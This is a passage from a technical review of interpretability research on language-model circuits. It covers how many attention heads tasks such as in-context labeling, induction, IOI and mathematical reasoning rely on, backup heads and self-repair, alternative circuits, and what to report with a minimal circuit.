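Gao and Gao started with 67 heads they had named for their roles. Some of these heads store the class of each example sentence at its label, some work out the class of the new sentence, and the readers and later heads copy the matching label to the output. Others, which they call brakes, make the model less likely to output the label it saw last. They then ablated other heads one at a time and added 12 that seemed to matter, for a total of 79 of the model's 1,152 heads.

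The keep-only test replaced the output of every head except the 79 being kept, but only at the last token. The model ran normally at all earlier positions, so the 79 heads had to read the stored labels but didn't have to store them. The late MLP layers also stayed intact. The replacement values came from another prompt with the same two labels. Margins are in nats, and the faithfulness scores are calculated from them.

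| Heads kept at the last token | Margin, symbols such as "foo" | Faithfulness | Margin, rare words such as "quil" | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.14 | 1 |
| 189 | 1.44 | 2.29 | 2.40 | 2.33 |
| 79 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| About 79 random heads from the same layers | −0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| None | −0.14 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |

Gao and Gao say that 79 heads account for about 60% of the margin. The plain ratios are 49% for symbols and 59% for rare words, so "half or a little more" is a safer description. Most of the missing part comes from the first 20 layers, where almost no head has much effect alone. Of the 640 heads there, 636 changed the margin by less than 0.02 nats when ablated individually, but ablating all the unlisted heads in those layers together lowered it by 0.16 nats on symbols and 0.29 on rare words. A longer list could include some of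 these heads, but any cut-off would be arbitrary.

The larger set adds 110 heads that Gao and Gao found on prompts whose labels are meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food". Keeping only this set more than doubles the intact model's margin. The 189 heads include the named brakes, but many of the remaining late heads also push weakly against the right answer, and the keep-only test switches them off. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete from layer 20 onwards because removing the other heads in those layers no longer hurts performance. That claim is fair if the aim is to find every head that helps, but it doesn't explain why the intact model's margin is only 0.55. A circuit with a faithfulness near 1 would have to include many of the weak suppressors.

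The choice of replacement value could have hidden these results. When Gao and Gao used average outputs on ordinary text, the margin was about −0.8 nats whether they kept the named heads, random heads or no heads at all. That test alone might have suggested that the named heads do nothing. They also report that they mistakenly took replacement values from the next prompt in a dataset that stored each prompt twice in a row with different label pairs. On symbol labels, the next prompt had the same list of sentences, so the replacements leaked evidence about the right class. The 79 heads then appeared to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats, but with properly matched prompts they fell 0.28 nats short of it.

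### Why Gao and Gao describe populations of heads

Gao and Gao don't offer a minimal set. They describe a group of heads with the same role as a population, and characterise it by the direction in the residual stream that it reads or writes. Their main argument is that one head can't write enough. A head's direct contribution to the margin is at most

m · ‖W·Δv‖ · ‖w‖ / ρ

where m is the share of its attention that goes to the relevant labels, Δv is the difference between what it reads at the two labels, and W is the matrix that turns what the head reads into what it writes. The answer direction w and the rescaling factor ρ are the ones from the margin formula in the first section. No head in Qwen3-4B wrote more than 0.2 nats directly. A margin of 1.3 nats therefore needs at least 1.3 / 0.2 = 6.5 heads, which means seven. If 1.3 nats is the change between two prompts with opposite answers,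 the minimum is four, because a head can go from +0.2 to −0.2.

The bound applies only to heads that write the answer to the output. A head that works earlier can have a large effect without writing any of the answer, as C does in the A-B-C model. Qwen3-4B has two such heads, in layers 22 and 23, which determine the class of the new sentence. Replacing their outputs with those from a sentence of the other class produced 40% of the full change in margin. The bound therefore can't rule out that each step has a small set of important heads, and Gao and Gao name small sets where they find them. It also doesn't explain why so many heads write the answer, since 46 heads supply 80% of a change that needs only four.

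If the amount each head can write were the only problem, a few amplified heads should be able to replace the rest. Gao and Gao tested this with three of the twenty strongest readers:

| Change to the model | Effect on margin, rare words | Effect on margin, symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Three readers doubled | +0.40 | +0.25 |
| Other seventeen readers ablated | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| Other seventeen ablated, three readers multiplied by four | −0.46 | −0.44 |

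Amplifying the three readers recovered about half of the loss on rare words and an eighth of the loss on symbols, but multiplying them by eight made things worse. Gao and Gao conclude that the other seventeen readers carry information that these three lack. This conclusion fits poorly with their earlier statement that a lack of signal in single heads plays no part. Strong amplification can itself do damage, so the test may understate what the three readers could contribute.

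A small transformer with 3.4 million parameters, trained from scratch on a synthetic version of the task, supports the bound better. It reached a margin of about 10 nats with only one or two readers in its last layer. The comparison is imperfect because the small model has no other task, but the result shows that the task doesn't require dozens of readers.

A population of heads can also have a large combined effect when each head has only a small one. In Llama-3.2-3B, none of the 288 heads in layers 16 to 27 individually changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 changed it by no more than 0.03. Gao and Gao ranked the heads by these small effects and tested the top of each ranking on new prompts. Ablating the 24 highest-ranked brakes together raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked readers lowered it by 0.56 nats, while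 ablating random heads had no effect. Ranking heads by their individual effects can therefore be useful even when those effects are small.

A smaller set of heads may still be sufficient. Gao and Gao did not run the minimality test from the IOI study, which measures whether a head matters after some other heads have been removed. They also didn't prune the 189 heads, so 189 is an upper limit set by their screening rules.

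### Induction beyond the five clearest heads

Five heads in GPT-2 small clearly behave as induction heads, but ablating them leaves more than a third of the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence intact. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looked for the rest with a method that uses only the model's weights. (This is not the Wang who led the IOI study.) For every earlier head that writes through a matrix W and every later head that reads through a matrix R, the strength of the potential connection is

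C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

The connection between two attention heads is strong when the later head reads from the same directions in the residual stream that the earlier head writes to. Wang selected 1,051 unusually strong connections from 28,512 candidates and used a clustering algorithm to divide the heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads.

Wang measured induction as the model's average loss on 128 random tokens minus its average loss on an exact copy that followed them. Fixing the outputs of the five induction heads at their means reduced this difference by 60.8%. Doing the same to the whole community reduced it by 94.7%, while doing so to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer typically reduced it by 1.9%.

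Wang interprets the difference as evidence of redundancy in the other 25 heads, which have almost no effect individually. That is possible, but the difference could also arise because induction heads depend on earlier heads, such as one that records the preceding token. Removing those earlier heads would harm induction even if nothing in the community were redundant. Ablating the 25 heads while leaving the five intact would help distinguish these explanations. If the five still produced most of the gain, the others would mainly be alternatives to them, whereas a large loss would suggest that the five depend on the others' output.

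The result also doesn't mean that induction needs 30 heads. The clustering algorithm grouped the heads without testing whether each one contributes, and Wang tested only the effect of removing the whole community. Keeping only heads from the community and ablating all others might show that far fewer than 30 are enough, or that even all 30 are too few.

Wang repeated the experiment in six models, up to Pythia-2.8B. In the larger models, the community can contain more than half of a layer's heads, which leaves too few others for a control set of the same size. If the community has 20 of a layer's 32 heads, any control set of 20 from that layer must include at least eight of its members. Drawing the control from other layers avoids the overlap, but then a difference in damage may come from the layers instead of the heads. Wang reports both kinds of control for these models. Another option would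 be to ablate random samples of the community, small enough to match with equally many heads outside the community in each layer.

Heads may also be the wrong unit for this ability. In a second experiment, Wang identified the ten directions in the stream that the model's heads share most strongly, and chose the two that carry the most positional information relative to token information. Deleting these two directions before every layer and before the output removed 92% of the gain in GPT-2 small and 82–96% across six models. Deleting two random directions did almost nothing. So an ability that involves many heads can depend on a tiny part of the stream. However, the deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats in GPT-2 small and by 8.6 nats in Pythia-6.9B. An 8.6-nat increase means the model has largely stopped predicting text, so in that model the two directions are not specific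 to induction.

### Mathematical reasoning

Reasoning models write out long solutions before they answer, and are usually scored on whether the final answer is right. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 1,920 heads. They targeted what they call receiver heads, which focus their attention on a few earlier sentences of the solution. They tested the model on 32 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, with 16 attempts at each.

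| Heads ablated | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 128 | No significant change | No significant change |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 512 receiver heads, over a quarter of the model's heads, did significantly more harm than removing 512 control heads (p = 0.02). The true difference may be larger, because the two sets overlap. Bogdan and colleagues chose as controls the heads that focus their attention least, but in some late layers most heads were among the 512 receiver heads, so the control set had to include some of them. In a layer where 60% of heads are in the receiver set, a third of the control heads are too.

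The slow decline is weak evidence that reasoning needs hundreds of heads. Bogdan and colleagues ranked the heads by the shape of their attention, not by their effect on accuracy, so a smaller group of other heads could have a larger effect. They also didn't test whether the receiver heads could work without the others. With 32 problems, the confidence interval for the intact model's accuracy runs from 56% to 72%, which makes a modest loss hard to detect.

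Long solutions are also difficult to interpret because, as Bogdan and colleagues suggest, an ablated model may have time to correct its mistakes. The solutions they examined elsewhere in the study averaged about 4,200 tokens. The model would be compensating through the text it writes, whereas self-repair happens within one pass through the network. One could measure this by giving the ablated model the first half of a solution from the intact model and scoring only its next step. If individual steps got worse while final accuracy stayed the same, the model would be correcting itself along the way.

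The final score also covers several kinds of work. Bogdan and colleagues sort the sentences of a solution into eight categories, including planning, recalling facts, calculating and checking. Even if each had its own small circuit, the model would still need all of them to get the answer right. But an earlier result suggests that splitting up the problem may not yield small circuits. Dutta and colleagues reported in 2024 that Llama-2 7B needed about 400 of its 1,024 heads to keep 90% of its accuracy on the subtasks of problems that it solved step by step. That model is old, and a different ranking of the heads might have given a smaller number, but 39% of the heads is far more than the handful that suffice for subject-verb agreement.

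### Four necessary heads that aren't sufficient

*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) takes six adjacent layers, containing 192 attention heads, from the 60-layer Gemma 4 31B and leaves their weights unchanged. One small trained layer converts strings of bits into inputs for these layers, and another converts their output back into bits. The four tasks are copying a string, recalling the item paired with a cue, adding binary numbers and applying a simple rule that updates a row of cells. The experiment therefore tests what text-trained layers can do with newly trained input and output layers, not how Gemma performs any task in ordinary use.

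Bektursun named four heads that passed two tests. On English sentences, each was among the heads that attend most strongly to earlier copies of the current word. On at least one of the bit tasks, each was one of the two heads whose removal did the most damage. The next table gives the share of wrong bits, which is 0.50 for guessing.

| Heads running in the slice | Recall | The other three tasks |
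|---|---|---|
| All 192 | 0.05 | 0.22–0.27 |
| All except the four | 0.07 | 0.43–0.47 |
| Only the four | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Four random heads | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.49 | 0.50 |

On three tasks, the slice does badly without the four heads, but the four do no better than chance on their own. On recall, they are neither necessary nor sufficient. This is surprising because one of them, head 2 in layer 27, had earlier been the most important single head for recall. Bektursun attributes the change to retraining, since newly trained input and output layers may use different heads in the slice. If so, the list of four heads applies to one trained version of the whole system and can't be determined from the unchanged Gemma weights alone.

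Bektursun also pasted that head's output from one recall problem into another. Accuracy fell from 94% to 56%, but the model didn't switch to the other problem's answer. The head evidently helped find the answer but wasn't the only component carrying it. Some of the drop may also have come from the pasted output itself, which contains information about the wrong problem.

The keep-only result is weaker than it looks. With 188 heads set to zero, the later parts of the slice probably receive values they have never received before, so any set of four heads would fail. The scores for the named heads, random heads and no heads are almost identical, as they were in Qwen3-4B when Gao and Gao used averages from ordinary text. The experiment does show that these four heads are not enough under zero ablation. Finding out how many are enough would require testing larger sets, preferably with task averages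 in place of zeros.

### Telling the causes apart

A long list of components can have several causes, and they predict different results in further experiments:

| Possible cause | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Many weak writers | The effects of removing components one at a time add up to roughly the effect of removing them together |
| Several subtasks in one score | Each step needs few components when tested separately with the right inputs |
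| Mixed prompts | Each kind of prompt has a small circuit, but the circuits contain different components |
| Too coarse a unit | Neurons or directions in the stream give a much smaller circuit without more general damage |
| Redundancy | Removing any one component costs little, and removing them together costs far more than the sum |
| A poor ranking or replacement value | Another ranking or another value gives a much smaller circuit |

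Single-head ablations do not distinguish weak writers from redundant ones. Telling them apart requires comparing the heads' separate and joint effects on a score such as the logit difference, not accuracy. Heads that suppress an answer complicate this comparison. On rare-word labels, Gao and Gao found that ablating the unnamed heads in layers 22 and 23 together lowered the margin by 0.36 nats, although their separate effects summed to a loss of only 0.01. The harmful removals added up to 0.32 nats, close to the joint loss, but removing other heads individually raised the margin and offset nearly all of this in the total. Those gains disappeared once the rest of the heads were gone, probably because the heads had been suppressing an answer that was no longer there. Adding up the losses and gains separately keeps this offset from being mistaken for strong redundancy.

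Gao and Gao's list is long partly because they mixed prompts with word labels and prompts with symbol labels. On word labels, with only the heads named so far, the model lost 2.16 of the 2.86 nats that the examples added to the margin. With 110 more heads, it lost only 0.16. These 110 heads attend to the same labels on symbol prompts, but individually they matter little there. Gao and Gao suggest that many more heads can copy a familiar word than an arbitrary symbol. Mixing can't be the whole explanation, since 79 heads were not enough even on symbols alone. Adding the 110 heads together also raised the symbol margin from 0.27 to 1.44 nats, so their small individual effects aren't evidence that the model doesn't use them on symbol prompts.

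A task made up of several subtasks can involve a long list of components even when all the prompts are alike. Testing for this requires giving each step correct inputs, for instance by starting the model from a correct partial solution. Otherwise, if ablating some heads causes an error in an early step, every later step will also seem to depend on those heads.

A single step can be spread across many heads even when what they write is simple. About twenty heads in Qwen3-4B store the class of an example sentence at its label. None of them carries more than 5% of the effect, and ablating six of them does no more harm than ablating six random heads from the same layers. Yet for each task, they write a single direction in the residual stream. Gao and Gao also added such a direction by hand on a task the model can't learn from examples, labeling words by a parity rule. Accuracy rose from 50% to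 71%, while random directions had little effect. The twenty heads are the relevant count for a claim about which heads to remove, but the direction is more useful for explaining what the model stores.

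## Backup components and alternative circuits for the same task

A search for a minimal circuit can leave out components that matter for the task. Components that do little in the intact model may do more once others are removed, and repeated searches may find different circuits that all perform the task.

### Self-repair in the IOI circuit

In the best-known example, from the IOI study of GPT-2 small, ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup name movers contributed more to the correct name's logit than before. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The logit difference fell by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

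Gong and colleagues measured the effect of this response by removing the name movers again while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. About two thirds of the original difference remained, and other responses may have helped to preserve it. For example, the negative name movers lower the correct name's logit less when the name movers are gone.

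In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of the model's top token. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair more systematically and described two mechanisms that need no dedicated backup components.

Rescaling the residual stream before the output can offset part of the loss from removing a head. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 and one head contributes 1.0 of it. Removing that head leaves 3.0, but it also shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor. If that factor falls by 10%, the difference becomes 3.0 / 0.9, or 3.33. Rescaling has then recovered a third of the loss, although no other component has changed its output.

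In the second mechanism, late neurons erase part of what an earlier head writes. If a head writes 1.0 and a neuron subtracts 0.4 in response, their net contribution is 0.6. Ablating the head also stops the erasure, so the model loses 0.6 instead of 1.0. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Finding backups by ablating twice

Ablating heads one at a time can't distinguish a silent backup from an irrelevant head, and neither can any other score computed only on the intact model. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank heads by the growth:

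growth(u) = size(effect of ablating u without S) − size(effect of ablating u with S present)

Here S is the set of components removed first, and u is the head under test. In the A-B-C model, removing B costs one point of accuracy while A is present and 45 points once A is gone, so B would rank high. To measure the size of an effect, let v be the change in each token's logit and p the token's probability in the intact model. Then

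size(v) = average over prompts of Σ p · (v − v̄)²

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and v̄ is the average of v weighted by p. Subtracting v̄ means that raising every logit equally counts as no effect. The method needs no right answer and no gradients, only two runs per head plus two that all heads share.

The next table shows how well five rankings separate the eight known backups from the other 133 candidate heads, measured by AUC (0.5 is chance).

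| What the ranking uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient estimate from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two conditions | 0.941 |
| Growth in the head's direct contribution to the logit difference | 0.971 |

The growth in a head's effect after removal identifies backups better than the effect itself, because it leaves out heads that matter equally in both conditions. How well it works also depends on which heads are removed first. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets at similar depths to the name movers whose removal did about as much damage. When they removed the 16 best matches, growth identified the backups with an AUC of only 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

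The score of 0.941 partly reflects agreement between two similar measures, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by a change in direct contribution, much as in the last row of the table. Backups are also rare among the candidates. The average precision, which depends mostly on the top of the ranking, was 0.557, so a short list of the top-ranked heads would still include some that aren't backups. Because the ranking uses the squared effect, a head that becomes more harmful can rank as high as one that becomes more helpful.

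The freezing test does check the direction. With the name movers removed, freezing the eight heads with the largest growth lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, more than freezing the known backups did. Freezing the eight heads with the largest effects after removal lowered it by only 0.03. Gong and colleagues also added each group to a circuit without backups and measured how closely the circuit's response to losing the name movers matched the model's. The mismatch fell from 0.47 to 0.24 with the largest-growth heads, but to 0.18 with the largest-effect heads, which had failed the freezing test, so a circuit can evidently match the size of the model's response without containing the heads that produce it.

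Evidence beyond the IOI backups is weaker. Across 12 tests on four groups of mechanisms, growth correlated positively with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to induction circuits always worked better than adding random heads. It worked better than adding each model's next-strongest induction heads, a harder comparison, in five of the eight.

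### Whether the backups were already responding

Removing a component only compares the model with and without it, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on from one that has been responding in proportion all along. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that most apparent self-repair is of the second kind. They gave four models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, pairs of statements that differ in a single fact and asked whether each statement was true. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for a little over half of the verdict.

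Instead of deleting the core, they set its activation to a chosen dose λ:

a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ · (a − a′)/2

Here a is the activation on the statement itself and a′ the activation on its partner. A dose of 1 is the intact model, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 inserts the partner's value. At each dose, they measured how much other neurons and directions contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a line:

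contribution(λ) = own + γ · λ

If own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the component contributes −1.0 in the intact model, so it works against the verdict. With the core's signal removed, it contributes +0.5. An ordinary ablation would make the component look like a backup, although it follows the same rule in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight.

Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. A component that switched on suddenly would not follow such a line. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses checked. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

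This is good evidence that many responses are gradual, but "opposition" describes only some of them. A counterweight must have a negative slope, though its contribution in the intact model can still be positive. The eight IOI backups together write 0.57 in favour of the right name in the intact model, and they write more once the name movers are removed. "Opposition" better describes the negative name movers and the erasing neurons.

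The two accounts also overlap. Gong and colleagues found that the backups respond more as more name movers are removed, which a steady slope would also produce. On either account, the backups belong in a complete circuit. The accounts differ in practice because a researcher who expects a steady response can look for it with small changes to the intact model, without deleting anything.

Most of the evidence for the dose account comes from one task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose output promotes or suppresses words related to truth, so the 52 counterweights are not a representative sample of the models' components. The line also holds only for doses between −1 and 1.

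Ordinary ablations can fall well outside that range. If a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, the neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron to zero is then a dose of −2 on the true statement and +2 on the false one. This pushes the model towards "false" on both statements instead of removing the signal, and part of the "repair" is a response to that push.

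### A second search after removing the circuit

A direct way to look for a replacement is to remove a circuit and search again in the rest of the model. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, did this for a task in which the verb suggests whether a person or a thing comes next. A model should give higher logits to nouns such as "engineer" after "The bridge was inspected by the", and to nouns such as "storm" after "The bridge was flooded by the". The score is the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus that of several hundred nouns for things.

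Punzo and colleagues ranked edges with EAP-IG and took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. This circuit contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen3 4B and 7–13% in GPT-2 small, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Ablating only the 20 highest-ranked edges lowered faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, while ablating other sets of 20 edges did not have a comparable effect. They then removed either these 20 edges or the entire circuit and repeated the search, but found no strong backup circuit in either case.

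The result is evidence against an easily found replacement, but it doesn't show that each part of the circuit is irreplaceable. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the highest-ranked edges. Many tasks depend on that layer, so removing its main input could prevent any other route from working. A more informative experiment would keep this connection and remove only task-specific edges. Testing the reduced model on an unrelated task would also help show whether it still works at all.

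### Two IOI circuits that share 4% of their edges

A search can also look for alternatives without removing anything. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, find one circuit and then penalise the next search for reusing its edges. (They are not the group that described AND, OR and ADDER gates.) They use DiscoGP with zero ablation, masking only edges. For a first circuit R, the second search minimises

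task loss + λs · (size) + λc · (completeness loss) + λo · (overlap with R)

overlap with R = (1 / number of edges in the model) · Σ σ(l), summed over the edges in R

Each edge has a trainable number l, which σ converts into a value between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the search favours keeping the edge. The completeness loss is lower when removing the circuit makes the rest of the model fail. A larger λo increases the penalty for reusing old edges, but the search can still keep one if the task loss would otherwise rise too much.

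On IOI in GPT-2 small, this gave two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name on every prompt. Of the 2,351 edges in at least one of the circuits, only 96 are in both (an overlap of 4.1%). On eight other tasks, mainly grammatical agreement, the overlap was 5–11% and every circuit scored above 91%.

Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% edge overlap as close to chance, but two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, half the actual number. The overlap in nodes is much larger. The circuits use 68% and 73% of the model's nodes and share 64% of the nodes that appear in either. They are therefore nearly separate sets of connections among mostly the same nodes, and neither is a small set of heads.

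Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20. This count makes the circuits look more different than they are, because adding runs can only lower it. An important edge with a 90% chance of appearing in each run would appear in all 20 only 12% of the time.

The 20 circuits have only 11 edges in common, but those edges alone scored over 90%. Chen and colleagues reduced them to three edges, with an accuracy of 86.7%. When they prohibited all three, the search no longer found an IOI circuit that scored above 80%.

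They still conclude that no edge is indispensable, because the search succeeded without the core when the prompts were all in the ABBA order or all in the BABA order. But using only one order makes the task easier than IOI. In ABBA prompts the right name always comes first, so a circuit can answer every prompt correctly by picking the first name, without detecting which name is repeated. For BABA prompts, picking the second name is enough. Success on each order separately therefore doesn't show that the model has another way to do IOI.

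### Whether the search finds routes or builds them

Chen and colleagues argue that the alternative circuits are already active in the intact model, unlike backups that respond to damage. High accuracy in a keep-only test can't prove that they are active there, because a learned mask can create behaviour that the full model lacks, as it did for the nonsense rule about male and female names.

The complement of the first circuit (the model with only that circuit ablated) still contains 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, yet it chooses the right name on only 46% of prompts. If the second circuit were an independent route, most of its accuracy should survive. The 96 missing edges may be essential to both circuits, or the second circuit may work only when the rest of the model is ablated. Running the second circuit without the shared edges would help distinguish these explanations. The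 low score is also partly due to the search, because the completeness loss rewards circuits whose removal breaks the task.

The three-edge circuit is stronger evidence that a search can build a new route. Its edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logit of "Mary" in the intact model.

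In the three-edge circuit, nothing reaches the head's query and key inputs, so it can't select a token and presumably gives all tokens equal weight. "John" occurs twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the logits of the names it reads would lower "John" more and leave "Mary" ahead. If this explanation is right, the circuit gets the answer from how often each name occurs, using a head that normally lowers the right answer's logit.

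The ablations of these three edges in the full model are harder to interpret. Removing any one edge left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. The edges form a single chain, so removing one should break it, and removing a second should have little further effect. Two of the edges involve only head 10.7, whose removal from the IOI circuit increased the logit difference in the original study. This result needs an independent check before anyone uses it as evidence about the intact model.

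How strictly the score constrains the circuit matters too. With Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues compared a loss that covers only the task with KL divergence from the full model:

| Search on IOI | Average edges | Accuracy | Lowest overlap between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss | 320 | 98.7% | 6.4% |
| KL divergence from the full model | 499 | 97.0% | 34.0% |

They suggest that KL divergence makes the circuits look more stable because it favours edges that preserve the model's whole output, including parts irrelevant to IOI. But requiring a circuit to match the whole output also rules out those that get the right name by unusual means, so the search has less freedom to build a new mechanism.

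Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that different circuits can have nearly the same effect. They treat each edge's effect on the output as a fixed vector, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' vectors. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable sums, at least two circuits must have nearly the same effect. But the number of distinguishable sums grows exponentially with the number of prompts.

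The proof counts one edge per head or MLP layer, which gives 156 edges in GPT-2 small and fewer than 2^156 circuits of any one size. The proof requires the number of circuits to exceed its limit on the number of sums, but with 156 or more prompts that limit is at least 2^156. Two circuits with the same effect could also both be bad at the task, which the proof rules out by assuming that their outputs stay close to the full model's. The proof therefore gives little reason to expect many good circuits for a task tested on hundreds of prompts.

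A more direct test would be to run the same search on a nonsense task, or on a copy of the model with random weights. One could also leave the model intact and replace only the signals on the second circuit's edges with those from a counterfactual prompt. If the model uses this circuit, its preference should move towards the other name.

### Shared cores and differences between runs

Makou and colleagues instead interpret the circuits they found for copying rare and common tokens as different samples of one mechanism, which share a core but vary somewhat arbitrarily in the rest. The circuits differed even between repeated searches on tokens of similar frequency.

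In a repeat of the main tests on subject-verb agreement, a shared core again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in all five Pythia models. As a check that the methods could detect a real difference, small transformers were trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying a token from the prompt or using a memorised pairing. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit search found differences in both edges and behaviour.

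This control makes it less likely that the tests missed two quite separate mechanisms for rare and common tokens. But the tests can't detect very small advantages, or differences at particular token positions or inside a component. They also concern copying and agreement, so they can't establish that Chen and colleagues' IOI circuits share a single mechanism. The 11-edge core with over 90% accuracy does fit a single mechanism better than 20 independent circuits.

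Some of the variation comes from the ranking method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same set of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. They traced part of the instability to EAP-IG's use of an average gradient, multiplied by the total change in a component's output. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies each step's gradient by the change during that step:

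Σ (gradient at step k) · (change in output from step k to step k+1)

Suppose a component's output changes by 0.9 in the first of two steps, when the score's gradient is 0, and by 0.1 in the second, when the gradient is 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5. CEAP multiplies the change in each step by that step's gradient, which gives 0 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, the actual contribution. Across three tasks and four models, CEAP circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as EAP-IG circuits and were similarly faithful.

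Different wording caused larger changes. Wu and colleagues computed a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. The researchers conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task because one can't list every possible wording.

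The overlap doesn't fully support that conclusion, because circuits with different edges can still work on each other's prompts, as they did for rare and common tokens. In Rai and colleagues' tests, circuits for most pairs of task variants transferred in at least one direction, but often in only one, so the choice of template matters. A circuit found on one template should be treated as specific to that template until it has passed a test on others.

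Overlap figures also depend heavily on what the researchers changed between runs:

| Source | What changed | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Punzo and colleagues, EAP-IG, animacy | Sample of prompts | 80–100% between runs |
| Chen and colleagues, ACDC, IOI | Order of heads within a layer | 29% across all runs |
| Chen and colleagues, DiscoGP, IOI | Random starting values | 18.5% between two runs |
| Chen and colleagues, DiscoGP, IOI | Penalty for reusing edges | 4.1% between two runs |

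The rows come from different tasks and circuit sizes, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A deterministic ranking on similar prompts can return the same circuit each time and still miss every alternative circuit. High overlap shows that a search is repeatable, but the model may still have other circuits for the task.

### What to report with a minimal circuit

A claim about a minimal circuit should include four further results:

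1. **Repeat runs.** Repeat the search with new prompts, new random starting values and, for a greedy search, a different order of components. Report the range of sizes and scores, including failed runs.
2. **Overlap.** Give the average overlap between pairs of runs and the overlap expected by chance, for both edges and components. Test the edges that appear in most runs as a circuit of their own, and test each circuit on the other runs' prompts.
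3. **The score of the complement.** Ablate the circuit, score the rest of the model, and compare the result with ablating equally many random edges from the same layers. If the search already rewarded a low score here, say so.
4. **A second search after removal.** Prohibit the circuit, and separately its core, then search again with the same settings. Report the best score at each size, along with the reduced model's score on an unrelated task.

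Chen and colleagues' results for agreement between determiners and nouns ("these eyes", not "these eye") show what the first three could look like. Twenty searches in GPT-2 small, differing only in their random starting values, found circuits with an average of 489 edges and 96.7% accuracy. Two of the circuits overlapped by 22.8%, compared with about 0.8% for random sets of 489 edges, and 17 edges appeared in all 20. The rest of the model scored 55.4% on average, a little above guessing. Repeating the search without those 17 edges would test whether good circuits for this task need them.
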